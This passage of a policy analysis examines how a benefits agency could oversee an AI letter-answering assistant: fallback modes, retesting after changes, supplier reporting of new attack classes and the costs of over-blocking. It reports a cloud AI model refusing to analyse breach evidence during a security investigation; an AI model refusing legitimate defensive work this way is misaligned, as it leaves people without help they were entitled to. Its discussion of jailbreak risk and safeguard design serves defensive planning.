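The agency also needs a fallback for when the assistant is unsafe to use. It could turn the assistant off or let it sort letters without opening any files. Suppose 4,000 letters arrive each week, and staff can answer 4,500 with the full assistant.

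| Mode | Letters answered per week | Backlog after one week | Time to clear it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assistant | 4,500 | None | – |
| Sorting only | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2 weeks |
| No assistant | 1,500 | 2,500 | 5 weeks |

The middle option makes it easier to act on an uncertain warning, because the agency loses less if the warning is false. Staff should practise both fallbacks, because otherwise they may not remember how to process letters by hand during an incident.

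The test result should expire when the system changes, for example when it gets a new model version, new instructions, access to another tool or a new kind of input, such as scanned photographs. The agency should also retest at regular intervals, because attackers improve. GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) concluded that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse and that safeguards needed continuous development.

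The most important trigger is news of a new attack class, which the supplier will often hear before the agency does. The contract could require the supplier to report, within two days, any new class that might affect the assistant, even if nobody has suffered harm and no fix exists. Incident rules that apply only after serious harm would come too late for this purpose.

Suppose attackers start using a new method, the supplier learns of it five days later, and a fix takes another ten days. If the supplier waits for the fix before telling the agency, the assistant will have handled about 8,200 letters with full access to case files. If the supplier reports the method within two days of learning of it, the agency can restrict the assistant to sorting after about 3,800 letters and begin checking the logs while the supplier works on the fix.

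### The costs of delay and over-blocking

The agency could add a safeguard classifier that holds back suspicious letters. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless letters, staff must check about 2,000 a year, which takes about 330 hours at ten minutes each. If it wrongly flags 5%, the checks take nearly 1,700 hours, roughly a full-time job. If the classifier is more likely to flag unusual writing, people who write in a second language will also wait longer for their benefits.

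Over-blocking can make other parts of government less safe. According to Cisco Talos, the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a breach of its systems in July 2026 when its main cloud model refused to analyse the evidence, which delayed the response. An agency that relies on AI to investigate attacks could face the same problem in an emergency. Cisco Talos argues that security teams should be able to customise safeguards and temporarily remove some of them under authorised circumstances. This would help defenders, but an attacker who took over an authorised account could do the same, so the agency would need to check identities carefully and limit how long the exception lasts.

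The same dilemma arises for public models when a user simply claims to have permission. A model that rejects every such claim will turn away many genuine defenders, while accepting them all will help the attackers in Talos's study. More testing can measure both kinds of error, but it can't establish whether a particular user is telling the truth. That requires outside evidence, such as a verified account or proof that the user controls the system under test.

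Delay also has drawbacks for the overseer. According to Morrison Foerster, Trump withdrew an earlier version of the June order amid concerns that it could harm American competitiveness. A 30-day review also postpones any improvements in the new model's safeguards, so users may spend another month with an older version that is easier to attack. This objection is weaker when the new model is much more capable, because jailbreaking it could do more harm.

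The practical difficulty for the benefits agency is how often the assistant is updated. Suppose the supplier releases a new version every six weeks, and a full retest with expert attackers takes four weeks. If the agency waits for the full retest each time, it will spend two-thirds of its time on an old version, perhaps with known weaknesses. It could instead rerun the fixed test in a day and start using the new version to sort letters. It would give the assistant access to case files only after the experts had finished.
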